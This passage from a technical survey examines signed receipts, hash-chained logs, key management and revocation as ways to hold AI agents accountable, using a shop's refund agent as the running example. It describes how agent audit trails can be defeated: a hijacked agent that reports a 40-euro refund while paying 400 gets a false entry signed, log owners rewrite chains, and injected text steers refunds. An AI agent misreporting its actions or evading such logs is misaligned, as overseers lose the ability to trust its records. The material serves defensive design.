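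An exchange is harder to forge when two parties with opposed interests each sign part of it. If the shop signs the request and the payment service signs the response, no one can forge the whole exchange unless the two collude or someone steals both keys. Signet, another system in the survey, has the tool's server sign responses with its own key. Figuera nevertheless gives Signet no credit for receiver-side signing in the comparison table. This is hard to reconcile with that description and makes Sello, Figuera's own system, look more unusual than it is.

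### Receipts from the service that received the call

Sello is for people who want to check an agent without trusting the company that runs it. Suppose the shop rents its refund agent from a hosting company:

1. The token that the agent presents to services contains the shop's public encryption key. The token issuer's signature covers this key, so the agent can't replace it with a different one.
2. The payment service verifies the token, then pays or refuses the refund.
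3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and reply, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the shop can read it, and signs the encrypted version with its own key.
4. It publishes the receipt in a public log, where outsiders can see which service signed it but not what it contains.
5. The shop searches the log for a hash of its token. For each receipt it finds, it verifies the log entry and the signature, then decrypts the contents.

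If the hosting company's own log shows a 40-euro refund but the agent requested 400, the shop can hash the 40-euro request and see that it doesn't match the receipt. The hash doesn't directly reveal the real amount. But if the shop knows the other arguments, it can try every amount up to 5,000 euros, which takes only 500,000 hashes. (AP2 guards against outsiders guessing a basket in this way by requiring shops to use signatures that include randomness, so that identical baskets don't give identical hashes.)

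Figuera compares the receiving service to a notary, who witnesses an act but is independent of the person performing it. The comparison works when a hosting company falsifies its logs, but not when the shop is in a dispute with the payment service, which has its own money at stake and could sign a false receipt to cover up its mistake. For that dispute, the shop also needs a request with its own signature. Sello also assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest.

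The cryptography adds little delay. On a laptop with a simulated log, the median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to verify one, not counting the network. Missing receipts are a bigger problem:

- An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipts.
- A log operator can return ten genuine receipts and withhold ten others. The shop could download the whole log or use several logs, but the current version of Sello doesn't prove that a search result is complete.
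- Services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

### Chaining the log, and publishing its latest hash

Signing each entry separately doesn't stop a log's owner from deleting one. A *hash-chained log* makes deletions visible by including the previous entry's hash in the next one. If eⱼ is entry number j, ℓⱼ is its hash and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then:

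**ℓⱼ = Hash(eⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ₋₁)**

Suppose entry 12 is the kettle refund and the log has 57 entries by noon. Changing 40 euros to 400 in entry 12 changes ℓ₁₂, which changes ℓ₁₃, and so on up to ℓ₅₇. Deleting or moving the entry has the same effect.

But whoever owns the log can make the change and quickly recompute all the later hashes. An auditor who receives only the new version can't detect the change, because the new chain is as consistent as the old one. The shop therefore has to put ℓ₅₇ somewhere the log's owner can't alter it, such as with an outside auditor or in a public log. After that, changing any of the first 57 entries without detection would require finding two inputs with the same hash, which isn't practical.

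A dishonest administrator can rewrite entries made after noon until the shop publishes the next hash, which gives them up to a day if it publishes once a day. The owner could also give different hashes to different auditors, so the auditors need to compare the hashes they receive. Sello's public log addresses this by having independent witnesses sign the log's latest state. The log arranges entries in a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. Showing that a receipt belongs to a log of a million entries then takes about 20 hashes rather than the whole log.

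K-Veritas, described in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026), is mainly for tying the numbers in a research paper to an actual run of the code, but it can also record agents. An outside server signs the start of a session and the final hash in its hash chain, without seeing the contents. As described, this protects the chain from changes only once the session ends. An operator who controls the machine could apparently rebuild the chain before then, so long sessions would need to send out hashes along the way.

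### What nobody can deny afterwards

Keita and Homan also define *agent non-repudiation*. The definition starts with a choice of which actions must be recorded, such as tool calls, file changes and messages. Each of these actions needs an entry that establishes which agent acted, the action's inputs and outputs, and its place in the order of events. After the session, nobody, including the agent and its operator, can deny or change any of this without a verifier finding the altered entry.

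The log would be of little use if the agent could act without creating an entry. Keita and Homan therefore require the system to commit an entry before any action on the list takes effect. Telling the agent to log its own work doesn't meet this requirement. In the shop, the gateway would write the entry before forwarding the refund, and the agent must have no other route to the payment service.

One entry can't quite meet both requirements, because an entry written before the refund can't contain the payment service's reply. The shop would need one entry before the refund, like a grant, and another after it, like a receipt.

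Even a perfect record of this kind doesn't prove that Alice wanted what happened. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of non-repudiation and call the difference between them the *intent gap*. *Key-holder non-repudiation* shows that the holder of a private key produced a signature, and existing methods provide it reliably. *Intent non-repudiation* would show that a person understood and intended the particular effect, and it remains an open problem.

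Suppose Alice signs "Sort out the complaint about order 1182", and the agent refunds 40 euros, sends a free kettle and adds a 100-euro voucher. Every signature is valid, and Alice can't credibly deny approving the task. But she can still reasonably say she didn't mean the voucher, because no signature covers the language model's interpretation of "sort out".

The phrase "non-repudiable proof of intent" in AP2's documentation overstates what a signature proves. A signed open mandate is good evidence that a key was used to approve the 60-euro maximum, and it can prove that a 70-euro purchase broke the conditions, but it can't prove that the customer wanted the 55-euro kettle with the bad reviews. The specification more cautiously describes the mandates as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw.

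American Express also seems to have found subjective instructions hard to verify. In October 2026 it published a framework, not yet in live use with any integrations, for recording what customers ask shopping agents to buy. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the company's planned protection against agent errors may not cover "subjective or non-verifiable" instructions, such as a request for the "best" product. A card company can check whether a price is within a budget, but it has no such test for whether a product is the "best".

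Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography can't close the gap. They suggest asking a person to approve consequential actions, or formally proving that an action falls within the original instruction. Asking Alice to approve the voucher narrows the gap a lot if she reads the request before approving it. Formal proof suits a precise instruction such as "refund 40 euros on order 1182", but "sort out the complaint" is too vague to prove that an action falls within it.

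Most organizations have a more basic problem, which is that they can't trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% could. For the rest, a signed record that reliably led back to Alice would be progress, even if it didn't establish what she intended.

### From the key back to a principal

The gateway can trace a record to Alice or the shop only through the table in step 1 of the verification, where a row links `shop-key-3` to `approvals.shop.example`. In the "speaks for" logic, that row is the premise the gateway couldn't derive from the request.

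Sello depends on a file that matches key identifiers with services and their public keys. The operator of a trust root signs the file, and Figuera calls this a stopgap. AP2 verifiers need users' credentials or a list of trusted agent providers. In both systems, somebody has to decide which keys to trust and establish whose they are.

An attacker could replace the shop's public key in the table with their own. Their forged records would then pass, but the shop's genuine ones would start to fail, so someone would probably notice. If the attacker instead adds a row that ties a new key to `approvals.shop.example`, both the forged and the genuine records will pass.

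## Who holds the signing keys

An attacker who can use `shop-key-3` doesn't need to add a row to the key table. Different people could forge the shop's approvals at different points in the key's life, from when software generates it until the shop deletes the last copy.

### From creation to destruction

Whoever runs the machine that creates a key can keep a copy. If a supplier generates `shop-key-3` and emails it to the shop, the supplier and anyone who can read the mailbox can sign as the shop. The shop can avoid this by creating the key where it will be stored and sharing only the public half.

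At *enrollment*, an administrator adds the public key to the payment service's table next to `approvals.shop.example`. The risk is that an impostor enrolls their own valid key, either by editing the table or by persuading the administrator that they run the approval service.

While the shop stores the key, anyone who can read it can sign, including someone who finds it in a backup or a crash dump (a copy of a program's memory that the system saves when the program fails). Once the approval service starts using the key, an attacker can also get a false signature without seeing the key, by sending the service a false request.

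*Rotation* means replacing the key on a schedule. The payment service usually has to accept both `shop-key-3` and `shop-key-4` for a while, because some approvals signed with the old key haven't been used yet. During that time, a thief can use either key. Rotation alone doesn't cancel the old key. In the receipt system that Figuera describes, old keys stay valid for checking earlier receipts, so a stolen one remains useful to a thief until the operator also lists it as revoked.

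*Revocation* tells verifiers to stop accepting a key. A thief can still use the key to fool any verifier that hasn't received the revocation. Finally, the shop destroys the private key and every backup of it, but keeps the public key because nobody could check the old records without it. A forgotten backup can do a lot of harm if even one verifier still accepts the key, but little otherwise.

Little of this is settled for AI agents. In its February concept paper, NIST asked the public how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys.

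### Five places to keep the key

Storing the signing key in a file on the agent's machine is the easiest option and the least protected. The shop can instead run a separate signing service, such as its approval service, which keeps the key on another machine and signs on request.

A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a device that creates keys, signs with them internally and is built not to release them. A *protected execution environment* is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the rest of the computer can't read. A person's key is usually stored in a chip in her phone or in a small USB device, which signs after she enters a code or touches a sensor.

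| Where the key is | Who can copy it | Who can get a false signature without copying it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| File on the agent's machine | Anyone who can read the file or a backup | Anyone who controls the agent | The shop enrolls a new key |
| Separate signing service | Its administrators, or someone who breaks into it | Anyone whose requests it accepts | Approvals stop until it is back |
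| Hardware module | Nobody, if the device is sound and no backup exists outside it | Anyone with permission to use it | The key is gone unless a second module has it |
| Protected execution environment | Nobody, if the chip and the code inside are sound | Anyone whose requests that code accepts | Approvals stop until the code restarts and regains its key |
| Person's device | Nobody, if the chip is sound | Anyone who can unlock the device or get her to approve the wrong thing | She can't approve anything until she enrolls another |

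The second column improves a lot as one goes down the table. The third column improves much less.

### A key that nobody can copy can still sign a lie

Suppose the shop moves `shop-key-3` into a hardware module, and the approval service has the module sign whatever the refund agent requests. An attacker takes over the agent and requests approval to send 4,000 euros to a new card. The module typically receives only a hash of the record, which doesn't show whether the payment is a kettle refund or a theft. The module signs the hash, and the payment service receives a valid signature even though the key never left the hardware.

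The module still helps once the shop notices the attack, because cutting off the agent stops the attacker from signing. If the key had been in a file, the attacker could keep signing from anywhere until the shop revoked it. But the attacker may have already collected signed approvals that don't expire until next year, so the signing service shouldn't let the requester choose the expiry dates.

Before it signs anything, the service should do the following:

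- Authenticate the caller, and confirm that this caller may request this kind of record.
- Insist on seeing the whole record instead of a hash, and fill in the issuer, time, expiry and single-use number itself.
- Compare the action with the policy, and with evidence of Alice's request that the agent couldn't have made up.
- Obtain the outcome directly from the payment service before signing a record that a refund took place.
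- Use each key for one kind of statement, so that nobody can pass off a signed login challenge as an approval.
- Limit how many signatures each caller can get, and log every one where callers can't edit the log.

The signing service is therefore a second enforcement layer with its own allowed-actor list. Like the refund gateway, it needs a trustworthy name for the caller.

### When a kernel signs for the agent

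In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a set of protocols in which a program called the kernel manages an agent's signing key and signs on the agent's behalf. The kernel runs separately from the agent's own program, either on the same machine or as a remote service.

To enroll the refund agent, a staff member would sign in through an account such as Google or GitHub and submit the agent's name and the permissions it needs. The kernel would create the key pair. A central registry would check the developer's signature and a hash of the agent's code, then sign an identity card that ties the agent's name to its public key and its maximum permissions. The agent's program could request signatures from the kernel but could never read the private key, so a malicious email that took control of the agent couldn't make it leak the key.

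Zou and colleagues offer three levels of storage for signing keys: a file that only its owner's account can open, the operating system's keychain, or a protected execution environment. They say the key never leaves its boundary at any level. That claim is doubtful for the file, because malware running under the same account could probably copy it. They recommend the file only for development and testing.

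A bigger question is what the kernel will sign. The security analysis assumes that the kernel "never signs payloads without authorization", and that attackers can control the agent's program but can't compromise the kernel's signing functions. But a hijacked agent could get a false log entry signed without compromising those functions. Suppose it refunds 400 euros, reports 40 to the kernel and asks for a signed entry. If the kernel relies on the report, the false entry will have a valid signature and a proper place in the hash chain.

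So safe storage alone doesn't support their conclusion that a valid entry proves the agent performed the recorded action. The kernel would also have to observe the refund, for instance by being placed between the agent and the payment service. Zou and colleagues exclude from their scope the related danger of malicious text tricking an agent into misusing permissions it really has. That is a fair limit for an identity protocol, but the refund agent that reads "refund all my orders" can still get its refunds signed.

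The handshake between two agents has a different weakness. Each kernel signs a random number it chose and sends the number and signature to the other. Both kernels then hash the two numbers and two signatures to compute a shared secret. As described, anyone who intercepts the exchange could compute the same secret, unless a separate encrypted connection hides it. An attacker may therefore not need the private key if the protocol around it is weak. The design may well change, because the paper sets out a position and leaves detailed proofs and performance tests for later.

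### What one issuer key exposed in 2023

Someone with the approval service's key can at worst forge the shop's approvals, but someone with a large identity provider's key can forge the identity of anyone who signs in through it.

In May 2023, hackers began reading email accounts that Microsoft hosts for other organizations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, reports in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that they made their own access tokens with a Microsoft signing key. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and several sources link to the Chinese government, got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, including the US Commerce Secretary's. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

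Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. Staff replaced the consumer keys by hand until 2021, when Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after a major cloud outage linked to that manual process. Microsoft had no automatic alerts to notify the responsible teams of the active keys' age.

The key should at least have opened only consumer mailboxes. But customers had asked for a single address that listed the signing keys for both consumer and business accounts. Microsoft provided one without properly updating the software libraries that check tokens. Those libraries didn't distinguish between the two kinds of key, so Exchange Online, the business email service, accepted consumer signatures. The payment service in the kettle example avoids this mistake by confirming which issuer each key belongs to. Together,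 the two faults let the group reach essentially any Exchange Online account in the world, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board.

The victims' access lists did not block the intrusion, because the forged tokens named real users who were entitled to read their mail. The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June. The next day it saw alerts from a rule it had built on a log that came only with a more expensive license. Most other victims learned of the intrusion from Microsoft.

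Nobody outside the group seems to know how it got the key. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses and said in a September 2023 post that the most likely source was a crash dump. It later found no dump containing the key, but didn't correct the post until March 2024. The order of events in June is also unclear, because the Cyber Safety Review Board says Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, two days before it discovered that someone was misusing it.

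Microsoft has since changed most of the stages at which its handling of this key failed. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) announced that a hardware service now generates, stores and automatically rotates the token signing keys for both consumer and business accounts. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) added that the consumer signing service had moved to virtual machines with protected memory, which Microsoft says is meant to keep keys safe even if an attacker compromises the program that signs with them. As of November 2025, Microsoft said that about 95% of its business signing machines had this protection and that its standard libraries checked more than 94% of the business tokens used inside the company. It had also divided many types of key into smaller groups, which limits what an attacker can access with one stolen key.

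All these figures come from the company. The changes address the key's age and excessive reach, but without knowing how the theft happened, nobody can say whether they would have prevented it. Safer key storage also doesn't fix faulty checking. The Entra ID flaw that let one researcher pose as other companies' administrators without stealing a key came to light in July 2025, after the keys had moved into hardware.

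### Which old records survive a theft

After a key theft, the shop has to decide which signatures to trust. Suppose a thief copies the payment service's receipt-signing key on 10 March. The payment service finds out on 14 March and publishes a revocation that takes effect at noon that day. The shop has three receipts with valid signatures from this key. A public log that the payment service doesn't control recorded them on 5, 12 and 15 March.

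Figuera proposes a simple rule for such cases. If t is the time at which the log added a receipt and R is the time of revocation, then:

**accept the receipt if and only if t < R**

| Added to the log | Result | What the shop can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Accepted | The thief didn't have the key yet, so the receipt is as trustworthy as before |
| 12 March | Accepted | Either the payment service or the thief could have made it |
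| 15 March | Rejected | It may be a forgery, or a genuine receipt that reached the log late |

The rule limits the damage to the four days between theft and revocation, but doesn't separate genuine receipts from forged ones in that period. For the middle receipt, the shop needs other evidence, such as its own signed request or a bank statement.

A date written by the signer would be useless here. On 15 March the thief could sign a forged receipt dated 5 March, and the signature would be valid because it covers whatever date the thief chose. The log would record 15 March. Even if the thief had submitted the forgery on 12 March and the rule had let it through, the week between the receipt's date and the log's date would give the shop a reason to look closer.

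The first receipt, from 5 March, is safe only if the shop knows when the key was stolen. Microsoft never established when it lost its key. If the payment service can't rule out a theft in February, the 5 March receipt is no more trustworthy than the one from 12 March.

The payment service could move the revocation date back to 10 March, which would reject the middle receipt along with every genuine one from those four days. But a dishonest service could falsely claim its key was stolen earlier to invalidate receipts it wants to disown, so someone other than the signer should have to approve a backdated revocation.

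A revocation also takes time to reach the shop. In Figuera's design, the shop may keep its copy of the key registry for up to 24 hours. If the shop downloaded the registry at 11:00 on 14 March, an hour before the revocation, it could still accept a receipt at 10:00 on 15 March that it would reject after the next download.

### Key epochs

The log rule works well for old records, but for permissions that somebody is about to use, it is simpler to refuse any issued before the theft. Goujon (2026) does this with *key epochs* in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*. The book, an October preprint from an IBM architect, describes AAM/5C, a model for letting agents run parts of a large organization's computer systems.

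An epoch is a number that goes up by one each time a key changes. Every signed permission contains the epoch of its key, and each gateway has a minimum epoch that it accepts. Suppose the shop is at epoch 7 when someone steals the approval key. It would respond in this order:

1. It revokes epoch 7 and raises the minimum to 8 at every gateway.
2. It creates a new key and signs the legitimate approvals again under epoch 8.
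3. It cancels any tokens that depend on epoch 7.
4. It uses the sealed logs to check again every action from the period when the thief may have had the key.

The thief can write "epoch 8" on a forged approval, but the gateway will check it with the new public key and the signature will fail. Gateways don't have to work out when a signature was made. However, Alice's genuine approval from 9 March fails too, and her customer has to wait until the shop signs it again. The same check would also reject the genuine record from 5 March if the shop applied it to old receipts, so the shop would want to use epochs for live permissions and log times for its archive.

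How soon the thief is shut out depends on how fast the new minimum reaches every gateway. If two gateways raise it at noon and a third at 12:07, the thief has seven more minutes at the third. Goujon calls this delay the critical quantity of the procedure and requires gateways to refuse requests when their revocation data is older than a fixed limit. With a five-minute limit, a ten-minute failure of the revocation service would stop refunds for about five minutes. Figuera's 24-hour limit would keep the checks running during such a failure but give a thief most of a day.

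The shop must also never lower the minimum. If a new refund policy is faulty and the shop wants the old one back, it has to publish the old text under a new epoch, because lowering the minimum to epoch 7 would make everything the thief signed valid again.

No measurements support the model yet. Goujon also leaves open how an organization should store the keys, and accepts that none of the model's guarantees hold if that storage fails.

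### What the remedies cost

Separate keys limit the damage from a single theft. If the refund policy, identities and records each have their own key, a thief who steals the identity key can pose as `refund-agent` but can't raise its limit or rewrite the log. Goujon uses five keys and forbids any person or program from holding two of them, since someone with both the policy key and the log key could authorize an action and then erase the record of it. The gateway checks the policy engine's signed decision as well as the signature on the permission, so a thief with only the permission key can't invent a 4,000-euro refund. The thief might still attach a second permission to a genuine 40-euro decision, unless the gateway also counts the payments made under each decision.

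Using several keys means more keys to rotate, and losing any one of them can halt refunds. The benefit disappears if all the keys are on one server with one administrator, a setup that is tempting for a small shop.

Requiring two or more signers protects against a single thief and against a single dishonest employee. The trade-off between forgery and lockout depends on how many signers the shop has to spare. Suppose each signer has a 1% chance of having a key stolen in a year and a 5% chance of losing it, all independently, and nobody replaces lost keys until the year ends. These rates are invented, but the pattern holds for other small ones:

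| Who must sign | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that the shop can't |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 5% |
| Both of two people | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three people | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Requiring both of two people to sign makes forgery a hundred times less likely than with a single signer, but nearly doubles the risk of lockout. Requiring any two of three people to sign makes both forgery and lockout less likely than with a single signer. These figures understate the risk of key theft if all three people keep their keys on the same kind of laptop and open the same malicious attachment.

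A second signature also takes time, so it makes sense to require one only where a false signature would do serious harm. In Goujon's model, any policy change that gives agents more freedom needs approval from two people, and one of them is an auditor who may not write the policies being audited. Either of them can tighten a policy alone, and each has a deputy for absences. In the shop, raising the refund limit from 50 to 500 euros would require both signatures, but one person could cut it to zero at once, so the worst a lone signer could do is stop refunds for a while.

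The gateway should verify both approvers' signatures itself. In the AAM/5C model, a separate key seals the policy after the two approvals. If a gateway checked only that seal, anyone who stole the sealing key could get a policy accepted without either person's approval.

Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. If the approval service gets a new key every hour, a thief who copies one at 10:20 can use it until 11:00. But a thief who is still inside the system at 11:00 gets the next key too, and whatever issues the hourly keys needs a longer-lived key of its own. Replacement also has to work every hour, because refunds stop when it fails. Microsoft chose availability when it stopped rotating its consumer keys after an outage, and the 2016 key shows the harm that choice can cause later. Automatic replacement, which Microsoft has now adopted, seems better than frequent manual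 replacement or no replacement at all.

Goujon wants each permission to last less than a second, which makes a stolen permission almost useless. The signing key still needs protection, because a thief who has it can produce new permissions.

Public logs supply the independent date that the revocation rule requires. They may also let the payment service discover a key theft within hours, if it searches the log for receipts that have its signature but match nothing it did. This works only if verifiers refuse receipts that aren't in the log, because otherwise the thief won't publish the forged ones.

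The log reduces privacy somewhat and adds some delay. Figuera notes that each entry shows a fingerprint of the agent's token, so an outsider can tell that several receipts belong to the same token even without reading them. The payment service can keep refunds fast by paying first and submitting the receipt in the background. But a genuine receipt signed at 11:59 on 14 March would fail the revocation rule if the log added it at 12:01.

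### Approval by reflex

Several of these remedies depend on a person's approval, which she may give without paying attention even when her key is secure. In its August post, NIST warns that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of *consent fatigue*. It compares this to an attack in which someone with a stolen password repeatedly sends sign-in prompts to the victim's phone until the victim taps "approve". Even without an attacker, an agent that asks for approval too often can train its user to approve requests out of habit, because she wants her work to continue.

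Suppose the refund agent sends Alice 80 requests on a busy day, and 79 are fine. By the afternoon she approves each one in a second or two. The eightieth is to send 50 euros to a stranger's card, and her phone signs it. The log then contains strong evidence that Alice approved the payment, though she never really looked at it. NIST makes this point about accountability in general, that thoughtless approvals undermine the evidence approvals are supposed to provide.

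A second signer doesn't help much if he is as tired as Alice or approves whatever she has approved. Asking for fewer approvals would help more. The shop could let the agent make small refunds to the original card without asking, and have it ask Alice only about new cards and larger amounts.

NIST mentions "flight plans", one approach companies are working on, in which the user approves a planned set of actions once. Alice might approve a plan to refund the 12 customers on a list, up to 50 euros each. One careful approval is probably better than 12 careless ones. But a mistake in the plan can affect up to 12 refunds, and the agent needs her approval again for a thirteenth.

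Agents can ask users for information as well as permission, and the NIST post points out that an attacker may use such a request to get the user's credentials. The Model Context Protocol warns developers against asking for sensitive information this way. A request for Alice's account recovery code would be especially dangerous, because an attacker who had it wouldn't need her phone.

### Replacing a lost key

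When Alice loses the phone that holds her signing key, she can't use that key to prove she should get a new one. The help desk has to identify her some other way, and anyone who can pass that check can impersonate her. If it asks only for a date of birth over the phone, anyone who knows hers can get a key in her name, however secure the chip in her phone was.

Agents have the same problem indirectly, through their operators' accounts. In InterSAGE, an operator must sign in with a provider such as Google to enroll a new key for an agent. Someone who takes over that account could probably enroll their own key for an unaltered copy of the agent. A Google account may in turn be recoverable through a phone number, and the phone number through a call to the phone company, and each of these may be a weaker proof of identity than the one before it.

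The shop can do better by preparing before anything goes missing. Alice could enroll a second key on the day she enrolls the first and leave it in the office safe, although anyone who can open the safe can then sign for her. Two colleagues who know her could confirm her request in person, which is hard to fake but slow if she is traveling. The shop could also block a new key from approving large refunds for a day and send a warning to her other devices. This gives the real Alice time to object, but delays her by a day when the request is genuine.

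Losing a signing key is easier to repair than losing an encryption key. Alice can switch to a new private key and carry on, because others can still check her old signatures with the old public key. In Figuera's system, the payment service encrypts each receipt for the shop, so if the shop loses its private encryption key, it can never read its past receipts again. A backup would prevent this, but it would also be one more place to steal the key from. It makes sense to back up encryption keys carefully, but not signing keys, since they can be replaced if lost.

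The trust root is the hardest key to replace because no higher key can sign its replacement. If the shop loses the signing key of its certification authority, administrators have to install a new root by hand on every gateway. Gateway operators then need a way to tell the shop's administrators from an impostor who claims the key was lost.
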